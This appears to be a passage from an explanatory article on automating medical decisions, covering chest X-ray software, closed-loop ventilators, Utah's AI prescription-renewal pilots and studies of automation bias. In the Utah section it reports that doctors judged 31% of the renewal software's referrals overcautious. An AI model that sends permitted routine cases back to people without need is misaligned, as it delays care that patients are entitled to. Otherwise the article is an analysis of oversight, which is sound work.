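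Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 600 are normal. At those rates, the software would report about 218 of the normal ones, and in fewer than half of such batches it would wrongly clear an abnormal one. Radiologists would still read about 780. The reduction in workload is modest because the software reports an X-ray alone only when its confidence is very high, and a hospital that wanted a larger reduction would have to accept more missed disease. The CE mark means that the maker may sell this product, but it does not show how many hospitals let it report without a radiologist.

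### Control: ventilators that adjust themselves

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who can't breathe well enough alone. Staff normally choose the size and rate of the breaths, the share of oxygen, and the pressure that stays in the lungs between breaths, then adjust these settings as the patient's condition changes. INTELLiVENT-ASV, a closed-loop system, makes the adjustments itself. It continuously measures the oxygen in the blood through a sensor on the skin, the carbon dioxide in the exhaled air, and the patient's own attempts to breathe.

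If carbon dioxide rises above its target, the patient needs more air per minute, and the software has to choose the number and size of the breaths. Six litres a minute could come as 12 breaths of 500 ml or 20 breaths of 300 ml. If 150 ml of each breath only fills the airways, the slower pattern delivers 4.2 litres to the parts of the lungs that absorb oxygen, and the faster one only 3 litres. But larger breaths stretch the lungs more. The software uses standard formulas to find the combination of rate and size that needs the least work and puts the least mechanical energy into the lungs.

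Clinicians set the targets and can override the system at any time. For a patient with a brain injury, for instance, they would aim for more oxygen than usual and set the pressure between breaths by hand. As the patient recovers, the system gradually reduces its support, and restores it if breathing falters. It can run a 30-minute test of whether the patient can breathe with minimal help, but a clinician decides when to remove the breathing tube.

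The largest test of this system is ACTiVE, published as *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026). Seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland randomized 1,514 adults within an hour of starting ventilation. The researchers analysed the 1,201 for whom the patient or family had given written consent. The main outcome was the number of days, out of 28, that a patient was alive and off the ventilator. The median was 16.7 days with the automated system and 16.3 with conventional ventilation under a strict protocol, and the difference could easily have been due to chance.

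The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a critical appraisal of the trial, reports that 37.2% of patients in the automated group and 36.5% in the other group died within 28 days. Severe oxygen shortage was less common with the software (16.0% against 21.1%), but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. The software also kept patients in a safer range of settings more often, though only 13% of patients had enough data to assess this.

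The Bottom Line slightly overstates the evidence when it concludes that the trial establishes the safety of automated ventilation. The results are compatible with a risk of death anywhere from 14% lower to 25% higher, and the trial excluded several groups for whom the software might work less well, including people with unreliable oxygen readings. A closed-loop system with a faulty sensor would keep adjusting the ventilator in response to incorrect readings.

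Earlier evidence was more favourable. In a meta-analysis of 62 trials, summarised by NEJM Clinician, automating weaning (the gradual reduction of support) shortened ventilation in adults by an average of 1.7 days. Those trials compared automation with usual care, whereas staff in ACTiVE's control group followed a protocol and checked at least three times a day whether patients were ready for less support. Automation may therefore help most in units that can't check so often.

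Automation probably also saves work. In *Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation*, a study of 24 patients with acute lung failure, staff typically made two manual adjustments in 48 hours with the software and 17 without it. If patients do equally well, a hospital short of nurses might reasonably choose automation for that reason alone.

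Closed-loop insulin pumps work on the same principle. A sensor measures glucose every few minutes and the pump changes the dose. But the wearer is usually at home, so the patient, not a nurse, answers the alarm.

### Orders: prescription renewal in Utah

Suppose the surgical patient lives in Utah, has recovered at home, and needs more anticoagulant tablets. Since January 2026, the state has let the company Doctronic test software that renews existing prescriptions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025.

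The patient proves her identity online and photographs the label on her tablets. The software looks for a more recent prescription in a national pharmacy database. She then answers questions about what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether she has had side effects, as well as her other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests that are due. The software compares her answers with clinical guidelines and, if they fit, recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days.

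The software may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The agreement lists 192 permitted medicines. Many are low-risk, such as vitamins and hay fever tablets, but the list also includes the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart rhythm drug flecainide. The state has since removed two drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

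A case can return to a human in several ways. The software must refer the patient to a doctor if it finds conflicting information or signs of a complication. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that software produced the renewal and can send it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

Under the agreement, a doctor must approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the software may issue renewals itself, and a doctor reviews each one afterwards. After that, doctors review only 5% to 10% of renewals each month. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, instead gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would require far more checking.

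The pilot has moved more slowly than many headlines suggested. In July 2026 the company expected to switch to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). But in October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor still had to approve every renewal, so the software was only making recommendations. The agreement ran for only 12 months, with the option of requesting an extension.

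TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results from the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, doctors would agree with about 655 of the 720 recommended renewals and want more information on about 65, and they would consider about 87 of the 280 referrals overcautious.

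| Software's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65, where the doctor wanted more information |
| Refer to a doctor (280) | 193 | 87, where the doctor thought the referral unnecessary |

The 65 renewals are the important group. A doctor now sees them before the pharmacy does. In the final phase, they would go straight to the pharmacy, and a monthly review of 5% to 10% would include only about three to six of them. Many of the 65 would probably do no harm. About three months after launch, the state said in a status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic analyzed disagreements between doctors and the software and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". The state also acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence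 of benefit.

The 91% agreement is also limited because the doctors judged each renewal from the information the software had gathered. If the surgical patient forgot to mention her recent operation, the doctor might approve the renewal too, and the case would count as agreement.

Utah went further on 5 October 2026, when Nolla Health began offering AI-generated prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels, including to patients who have never used them. HealthDay reports that a doctor will check the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then at least 10% each month. Two other pilots cover repeat prescriptions and pelvic floor exercises. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that oversight of the repeat prescriptions decreases in a similar way and that physical therapists review the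 exercise plans at first.

### Where the clinician's judgement goes

Automation removes the clinician from individual decisions, but people still have to choose the system, set its limits, handle the cases it can't, and check its results. These tasks can affect thousands of patients at once, so they may involve more power than writing any single prescription. They don't necessarily go to the clinicians who used to make the decisions.

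| Task | Eye screening | Ventilation | Repeat prescriptions in Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the system | Practice or health system | Hospital | State office approves the company; patient chooses to use it |
| Setting its limits | Maker and regulator | Maker, then the clinician for each patient | Company and state |
| Handling exceptions | Practice staff, then an eye specialist | Staff at the bedside | Company's doctors |
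| Checking results | Practice or maker, if either compares results with later examinations | Staff at the bedside, using monitors and the ventilator's log | Company's doctors, who check samples; state officials, who receive reports |

Intensive care staff keep the most agency. They choose targets for a patient they can see, and they can watch the effect and take over from the system. A general practitioner who uses the eye test has less, because she can choose whether to offer it but usually can't judge the photographs. In Utah, the doctor who first prescribed the anticoagulant may have no part in the renewal.

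ABC News reports that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the Utah programme. The head of the state's medical licensing board said he and his colleagues learned of it from the news. For the acne pilot, the state consulted the licensing board first, and a doctor chosen by that board will oversee the reviews. Doctors as a group can therefore regain some control over the limits even when no doctor decides individual cases.

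A clinician can also be named on a decision she did not make. Utah's agreement with Doctronic protects a clinician from disciplinary action for being the named prescriber of a renewal, as long as she does not deal directly with the patient. The acne prescriptions carry a clinician's name too. Both look like ordinary prescriptions on paper, but the named clinician may have had no part in the decision. Who should be responsible for a mistake is a separate question, although the maker of LumineticsCore has accepted liability for its results by contract.

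### Why a supervisor may not be able to step in

One of Doctronic's founders envisions software that would let doctors manage thousands more patients than they do today, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News. This is supervision by exception, in which the software handles routine cases and a doctor sees only the cases it refers.

The supervising doctor's workload depends on how many cases the software refers to her. If she supervised 10,000 renewal requests a month and the software referred 28% of them, she would have 2,800 cases to review. At five minutes each, these would take 233 hours, well over a full-time month. The company could reduce the referral rate to 5%, which would leave a manageable 500 cases and about 42 hours of work, but the doctor would then rely more on the software to identify the cases that need her review.

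A clinician can't correct a mistake she never sees, and software is unlikely to refer a case to her if it hasn't detected the reason for concern. If the surgical patient describes black stools as an upset stomach, the software might record a minor complaint and find no conflict to report, although black stools can mean internal bleeding. A clinician who knew the patient was taking an anticoagulant would probably ask more questions.

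Even when a case reaches the supervisor, she lacks the knowledge she would have gained by treating the patient. She has to read the history, find out what the software has done, and work out why it stopped. In a clinic this takes time. In intensive care, a doctor watching 20 automated ventilators might have to do it for two patients at once, with only a few minutes before one of them came to harm.

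Reviewing a sample of cases afterwards can help the company correct the software, for example if it often fails to ask about bleeding. But by then a patient in the sample may have taken the tablets for weeks. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objected to pilots of this kind because human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Continuous review of every case would restore the delay and cost that automation was supposed to remove, so the objection is in effect to automating the decision at all.

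A hospital could make supervision more effective by limiting how many patients each supervisor covers and by sending her a random sample of cases, including ones the software classifies as routine. It could also let her suspend a whole category of decisions. For example, if she found two mistakes with anticoagulants in a week, she could return all anticoagulant renewals to doctors while someone investigated.

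### The case for leaving the clinician out

The best argument for automation is that many patients would otherwise get a decision too late or not at all. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists found between 33% and 73% of more than mild retinopathy by looking into the eye. If 50 of 100 people with this disease attend an examination and the specialist detects it in 73% of them, 36 or 37 people get a diagnosis. If 90 of the 100 have photographs taken at their usual clinic and software detects the disease in 87% of them, about 78 do.

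The 90 is an assumption, but convenience does seem to matter. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomized trial called ACCESS, in which autonomous screening raised the completion rate among young people with diabetes to 100%. Completing the test is useful only if patients with a positive result see a specialist, and some of those who skip annual examinations might skip that appointment too.

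Consistency is another advantage. Critical Care Reviews notes that staff adjust oxygen for acutely ill patients intermittently, so a patient can spend the time between checks with too little or too much. A closed loop keeps adjusting the oxygen while the nurse is with someone else. Doctronic's software has to go through its whole list of questions at every renewal, whereas clinicians, the company claims in its proposal to the state, often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The company has an interest in saying so, but if it is even partly right, the software should be compared with a clinician hurriedly signing a renewal rather than with a careful consultation.

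A human check can make a good result worse. When physicians edited AMIE's drafts, for example, their changes harmed the diagnosis in about a fifth of cases. Pranav Rajpurkar, a computer scientist, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist, argued in 2025 that radiologists and software should therefore have separate roles instead of both interpreting the same image. Software might prepare the patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan, or draft the report after she has read it. Or the hospital could have software report some cases alone and radiologists read the rest.

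ChestLink fits the last of these arrangements. Because the radiologist never sees the images the software has cleared, she can't mistakenly find abnormalities in them, and she has more time for the difficult ones. But she also can't catch a cancer the software missed. Dividing the cases is better than sharing them only if the software reliably identifies the ones it can handle. A sensitivity of 99.9% would meet that condition. A product that cleared more images less accurately should not be allowed to clear them without a radiologist's review.

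### The case against, and some replies

Rare problems are hard to detect before a system is in wide use. Suppose the renewal software seriously harms one patient in 2,000. The chance that none of the first 1,250 patients suffers that harm is about 54%, so the two phases in which a doctor reviews every renewal could easily end without revealing the problem. If 100,000 people then used the software, about 50 would come to harm. A 10% sample would include about five of them, and the reviewer might not be able to see the harm in the record.

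Every copy of an automated system can repeat the same mistake, as with software that takes histories. This weakens the otherwise fair reply that doctors make rare mistakes too and nobody requires a new doctor to treat 100,000 patients under supervision. A better reply is that the state could extend full review for dangerous drugs such as anticoagulants and shorten it for vitamins, instead of counting all patients together.

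A renewal can also require more judgement than it appears to. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep refilling without assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar, said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient may mention a headache or a rash when she asks for a renewal, and someone has to judge whether the drug caused it.

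Eleven of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, explaining in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every renewal and that patients must still see a clinician at regular intervals. The first reason will no longer apply in the same way once the software can issue renewals before a doctor has seen them. The regular visits answer part of the board's concern if they are frequent enough for the drug being renewed.

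Some decisions depend on the patient's values. A surgical patient taking an anticoagulant might prefer a slightly higher risk of a clot to constant bruising. Software that asks about side effects could correctly classify the bruising as acceptable under the guidelines and renew the drug without asking whether she wants to continue. A designer could add that question and have the software refer anyone who hesitates to a doctor. But many patients only work out what they want by talking it over, and might tick "yes" because they need the tablets that day.

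Patients may also be unable to question the result. A person on a ventilator is often sedated, so relatives and staff have to notice discomfort or object on the patient's behalf. Someone who gets a clear result from an eye test can ask their general practitioner about it, but the practitioner may know no more than they do. Doctronic must offer a human review on request, which protects a confident patient who suspects a problem. This helps less if the patient is confused, has poor English or assumes that the computer must be right. However, the state has received anecdotal reports that patients value the software's round-the-clock availability and choice of languages, so some people may find it easier to question than a doctor they can seldom reach.

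*Beyond autonomy* argues more broadly that medicine needs software as a teammate, not a doctor. It describes an experiment in which researchers combined the best available AI agent for each part of a diagnosis. The combined system was right in 67.7% of cases, compared with 77.4% for a system whose parts were individually weaker but worked together better. This is good evidence that developers should test a whole automated system and not just its components. It doesn't show that such a system needs a clinician, because both systems were automated.

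The commentary also cites a study in which experts gave up correct diagnoses when software gave a different one. This is a danger of using software as a teammate, and Rajpurkar and Topol could cite the same result in favour of separate roles. *Beyond autonomy* accepts automation for frequent, low-risk classification, such as reporting normal X-rays, but rejects it for complex diagnosis and treatment. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the title suggests and is mostly about which tasks are low-risk.

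An automated system may come to do more than a regulator first allowed. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Utah's programme expanded from renewals to first prescriptions within a year, though through a different company and for drugs whose most likely side effects are redness and peeling. A sensible safeguard would be to treat each new drug or task as a new system, with its own period of full review, even when the software and the company are the same.

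## Automation bias and how it differs between designs

A patient relies on any clinician involved in the case to reject the software's advice when it is wrong. Automation bias makes clinicians less likely to do so. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed research from several fields. They noted that decision support improves overall performance in most studies, but that researchers often fail to recognise the new errors it can introduce.

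A new error is one that the clinician would not have made alone. If the junior doctor on the surgical ward correctly suspects bleeding but treats sepsis after reading "sepsis: high risk", the software has caused a new error. If she already thought the patient had sepsis, she is just as wrong, but the software did not cause her mistake.

### Why clinicians follow wrong advice

Accepting advice is less work than checking it. A doctor can accept a sepsis flag with a click, but to check it she has to examine the abdomen again, look at the drain and perhaps call the registrar. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease consultations, cites an argument that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think through all the information they have.

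Clinicians also learn to trust software that is usually right. Suppose checking a recommendation takes five minutes. If the software is wrong 15% of the time, a doctor finds one mistake for every 33 minutes of checking. If it is wrong 5% of the time, she finds one every 100 minutes, so she has reason to check less often. Doctors using the more accurate software can then miss almost as many mistakes. In 1,000 cases, doctors who catch 70% of 150 mistakes miss 45, while doctors who check less often and catch only 20% of 50 miss 40.

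According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's mistake when it has generally been reliable, they have several tasks to do at once and their shift is ending. Automation bias is reportedly strongest when the system advises that a case is normal. That seems plausible, since a doctor who reads "low risk" can move on to the next patient, whereas a warning of sepsis requires them to do something.

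Language models may add another cause of automation bias, because they write fluently and sound confident even when wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern but found no study that tested it directly.

### Counting the correct answers that clinicians abandon

To measure automation bias, researchers can record a clinician's own answer, show her the software's answer, and then record her final answer. They count how often she switched to the wrong answer in cases where she was initially right and the software was wrong. They call such a switch a negative consultation.

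The number of switches matters less to patients than the overall accuracy of clinician and software together, *T*. A simple formula connects the two:

*T* = *p*[*a* + (1 − *a*)*r*] + (1 − *p*)*b*(1 − *s*)

Here *p* is the share of cases in which the software's advice is right. The clinician's accuracy without help is *a* in those cases and *b* in the rest. When the advice is right, she corrects a share *r* of her errors. Automation bias raises *s*, the share of her correct answers that she abandons when the advice is wrong.

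The formula leaves out two possibilities that are probably uncommon enough to ignore in a rough calculation. A doctor who has the right diagnosis may misread correct advice and abandon it, and wrong advice may prompt a doctor who has the wrong diagnosis to think again and find the right one.

Suppose that *p* = 0.85, *a* = 0.78, *b* = 0.58, *r* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.3. These values are invented, but *b* is lower than *a* because cases the software gets wrong are often hard for people too. In 1,000 cases, the results would be as follows.

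| | Advice right (850 cases) | Advice wrong (150 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right before seeing it | 663 | 87 |
| Clinician wrong before seeing it | 187 | 63 |
| Answers that change | 112 errors corrected | 26 correct answers abandoned |
| Clinician right at the end | 775 | 61 |

The clinician and software together are right in 836 cases, or about 84%. The clinician alone would be right in 75% and the software alone in 85%. The software therefore improves her accuracy overall, even though automation bias leads to 26 fewer correct answers, but the pair is slightly less accurate than the software alone.

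A clinician who copied every answer would have *r* = 1 and *s* = 1 and would score 85%, like the software, while one who ignored it would score 75%. A clinician who followed right and wrong advice equally often would score between 75% and 85%. To beat the software, she has to accept good advice much more readily than bad. With the other values unchanged, she would match it by cutting *s* from 0.3 to 0.14 or by raising *r* from 0.6 to 0.67.

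The balance also depends on how often the advice is right. If *p* fell below about 0.57 and nothing else changed, the clinician would do better without the software. A hospital that moves a product to a ward with different patients could approach that point without noticing, particularly if staff still trust the product as much as they learned to elsewhere.

### Experiments with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the largest effect, which comes from a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from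 82.3% to 45.5%.

These falls overstate how many correct answers the radiologists abandoned, because the higher figures include cases where a correct suggestion helped them. The product was also imaginary, and it was wrong in almost a third of the later cases. Still, experience protected the radiologists only partly, and even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

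In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half of the physicians could consult ChatGPT-4o's ordinary recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Both groups could also use conventional resources, and consulting the chatbot was optional.

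Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed ones. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

The trial had no group without the chatbot, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. With the invented values above, a physician whose unaided accuracy on a case is 58% would reach 83% with right advice and fall to 41% with wrong advice. Missing help would then account for 25 points of the 43-point gap, and abandoned correct answers for only 17 (figures are rounded). The trial also can't show whether the course reduced automation bias, because every participant had taken it. But 20 hours of training did not fully protect physicians from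 bad advice that they were free to ignore.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine American states to decide how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians worked from written descriptions based on real cases. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease could cause the failure, alone or together, and each has its own treatment. Every clinician decided three cases without software and then six with a model's predictions. Three of those six included a prediction that the researchers had classed as potentially harmful, almost always because it was wrong.

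For the conditions with such predictions, clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw the predictions. Clinicians who saw the predictions gave treatment on 55% of the occasions when it was not needed, compared with 40% for those working alone, and missed 41% of necessary treatment, compared with 31%. Assuming that wrong predictions never corrected a wrong decision, clinicians abandoned about a fifth of their correct decisions. This is a rough estimate of *s*, because different clinicians and cases contributed to the 62% and 50% figures and both have wide confidence intervals.

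### The 7% in the pathology study

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 people who worked in pathology, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again with a prediction from a working AI model. The model made real mistakes, rather than ones planted by the researchers, because many of the images differed from those it had learned from.

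An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA sequencing needs. If an estimate is too high, the laboratory may test a sample with too few tumour cells and get a false negative, which could lead to the wrong treatment.

The study's abstract reports a 7% rate of automation bias. This is 38 negative consultations out of all 560 assisted assessments, including those in which the AI was right and those in which the first estimate was already wrong. The share of correct judgements that people abandoned, *s*, must therefore be higher. If people had received wrong advice after a correct first estimate 150 times, for instance, 38 switches would make *s* about 25%. Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% fits the range of 6% to 11% in Goddard and colleagues' review, but the comparison holds only if those studies used the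 same denominator.

In another 29 assessments, a wrong first estimate became right after correct advice. So on the 25% test, the AI did slightly more harm than good. Yet the estimates moved closer to the truth on average. The typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown. A hospital's decision to buy the software could therefore depend on which measure it used. Some of the switches in both directions may also be ordinary variation, because no group made the second set of estimates without the AI.

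The study also shows that a clinician can abandon a correct answer without trusting the software blindly. Rosbach and colleagues describe a final estimate *F* as a weighted average of the first estimate *I* and the advice *A*:

*F* = (1 − *w*)*I* + *wA*

If a pathologist's first estimate is 20%, the AI's is 40% and she settles on 30%, then *w* is 0.5. Splitting the difference is reasonable with two independent estimates of similar quality, but here it takes her across the 25% line. In a statistical model of all the answers, the first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. People moved towards the AI's estimate whether this improved their own or made it worse.

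Under the countdown, the weight participants placed on the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Negative consultations were no more common (19 of 280 assessments in each condition), but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without the countdown. More experienced participants relied on the AI somewhat less. With only 19 negative consultations in each condition, the difference in severity is suggestive at best, and a countdown does not closely reproduce the pressure of working on a ward with too many patients.

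### From experiments to practice

None of these studies can show how many patients automation bias harms. Experimenters use far more wrong advice than a hospital would tolerate, because they need enough mistakes to study. That could make participants more suspicious than they would be at work. But participants also have no real patient and will not be blamed for an error, which could make them less careful.

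The problem seems to occur in real care as well as in experiments. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a machine had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart rhythm drugs and anticoagulants.

Rosbach and colleagues also cite a pooled estimate from studies of electrocardiograms, prescribing and other tasks. It found that faulty decision support makes an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. If clinicians would get 30 of 100 cases wrong without the faulty support, they would get about 38 wrong with it. This effect is smaller than the one in the mammogram experiment, and is probably a more reliable guide to software in general.

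### Experts who ignore the software

Some studies find little or no automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared 37 studies of how people use AI to analyse data and make decisions. The results conflicted even among studies in which software suggested a single option to experts in the field, some of whom showed automation bias while others did not. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that the tasks differed in ways the studies did not describe. They also point out that people with too much to do may either accept whatever the software recommends or stop using it, and that nobody yet knows why their responses differ.

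The pathology study gives some support to the sceptics. Participants switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments. Rosbach and colleagues concluded that participants seemed reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first estimate, whether or not the advice was correct.

Clinicians can be even harder to sway in their ordinary work. The six who had used Epic's sepsis alert ignored it, and clinical officers at Penda Health often disregarded red alerts that experts considered sound. Their *r* was very low, and their *s* may have been too. A study that reports no automation bias therefore needs to show that its participants accepted good advice, because they may simply have ignored all advice.

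These findings can be reconciled with the experiments. Clinicians who have seen an alert fail many times have learned to distrust it, as in alert fatigue, while participants in most experiments use a new product that has not yet failed them. The mammogram experiment began with ten correct answers to build participants' trust. Automation bias may therefore be a bigger danger with good software than with the poor software that many hospitals have had until now.

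Clinicians may also be unable to tell when the software has misled them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, asked 185 second-year medical students to rank the possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the chatbot than the remaining students did. They could tell that it had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was for the better. Students who started with the weakest answers gained the most. Experienced doctors might judge the chatbot's influence better.

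### Warning clinicians about doubtful advice

One way to lower *s* is to tell clinicians which recommendations deserve more scrutiny. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial of 72 physicians with AI training. Each physician evaluated six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. This time both groups received the same flawed advice.

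One group also received a nudge, a prompt that steers people without restricting their choice. Its first part reported ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, so that physicians would know roughly how far to trust it. The second gave each recommendation a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, both based on the average of three language models from different families. Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

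This result is encouraging, though the true benefit could be quite small. Because physicians received the traffic light and the general accuracy figure together, the trial can't show which of them helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because it distinguished between cases, whereas a general accuracy figure doesn't help a physician know which recommendation to doubt.

The traffic light is itself automated advice, so it can cause the automation bias it is meant to reduce. Suppose it turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. In the worked example of 1,000 cases, 120 wrong and 85 right recommendations would get a red light, and 30 wrong ones would get a green light. Physicians might follow those 30 more readily than they would with no light. If they abandoned 10% of their correct answers after wrong advice with a red light and 50% after wrong advice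 with a green one, *s* would average 0.18. That is lower than the original 0.3, but patients whose wrong recommendations got a green light would be worse off than with no light.

The result might also be weaker for mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself. Other language models may easily spot an error that a researcher has inserted into a recommendation, but they might share ChatGPT's own errors, particularly if they all work from case notes that leave out a crucial fact. On the surgical ward, three models given notes that don't mention the drain could all approve a diagnosis of sepsis.

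### Withholding doubtful advice

Another remedy, called selective prediction, is to hide advice that is likely to be wrong. Its designers usually assume that a clinician who gets no advice will decide as she would have alone. Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption with 134 of their 259 clinicians. These clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each potentially harmful prediction, but still saw the model's other predictions for the same patient.

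| Decisions on the affected conditions | No software | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment missed when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level, but clinicians still missed far more necessary treatment than when they worked alone. Clinicians who saw the predictions (middle column) missed almost exactly as much. Hiding bad advice was therefore no worse than showing it, and it removed one of the two harms. Whether that is enough depends on the illness. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that for respiratory failure, a missed treatment may be more dangerous than an unnecessary one.

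They offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Or the remaining predictions may have drawn their attention to other diagnoses. A doctor who sees "heart failure: likely" next to a blank for pneumonia could easily settle on heart failure without considering pneumonia. If so, it might be better for the hospital to replace the blank with a reminder that pneumonia remains possible and needs its own assessment, though that wording would need testing.

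When the model deferred, clinicians who had used decision support before missed treatment slightly more often than when they worked alone. The increase was 2 percentage points, compared with 13 for clinicians who had not used it before. The experienced users may have better understood what the deferral message meant. But the researchers did not design the study to compare these groups, and the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians.

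The study tested a nearly ideal version of the remedy. The researchers knew the true diagnoses, so they withheld every wrong prediction and only a few right ones. Without those diagnoses, a real product can only withhold low-confidence predictions, so it would still show high-confidence mistakes and would hide some good advice. Clinicians would then benefit less than in the experiment, and missed treatment would quite possibly increase by the same amount.

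### Feedback as a way to learn when to trust

Warnings and withheld predictions are both meant to make the selection for the clinician. She could also learn to make it herself if she found out, case by case, whether the software had been right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments on people working with AI. Synergy here means that the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. In the worked example, this would require *T* to exceed 85%.

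Synergy was greater in experiments where participants learned the correct answer after each trial. It tended to be positive when participants got both this feedback and explanations of the AI's reasoning, and negative when they got explanations without feedback. This fits the earlier concern that a plausible explanation can raise a doctor's confidence in a wrong prediction. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that feedback caused the improvement.

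In medicine, feedback is often slow or missing. The junior doctor will probably know by morning whether her patient was bleeding, but a pathologist may never learn the true percentage of tumour cells in a slide. A hospital could instead have staff practise on past cases with known outcomes, including some that the software got wrong. This would also give new users some of the experience with software errors that seems to protect clinicians from poor alerts, ideally without teaching them to ignore good ones.

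### How the bias could change with the design

Few studies compare the designs directly. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, by Strong, Rogers and colleagues, covers 140 studies of people and AI working together in healthcare, published from 2015 to October 2025. Most of the evidence was about interpreting diagnostic information, with less about triage or choosing treatment, and researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently. Differences between the designs therefore mostly have to be inferred.

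| Arrangement | How automation bias could cause harm | What researchers have measured | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Doctor drops a correct diagnosis, or relaxes because no alert appears | Effects of wrong advice on written cases and images | How often this happens in live care, apart from a few examples such as electrocardiograms |
| Integrative | Doctor accepts a note built on incomplete evidence, and later staff rely on it | How physicians edited AMIE's drafts | Whether a finished note makes wrong advice harder to reject |
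| Collaborative workflow | Doctor revises a correct first answer, or takes an echo of it as confirmation | Changes in answers before and after advice | Whether committing first protects her in live care |
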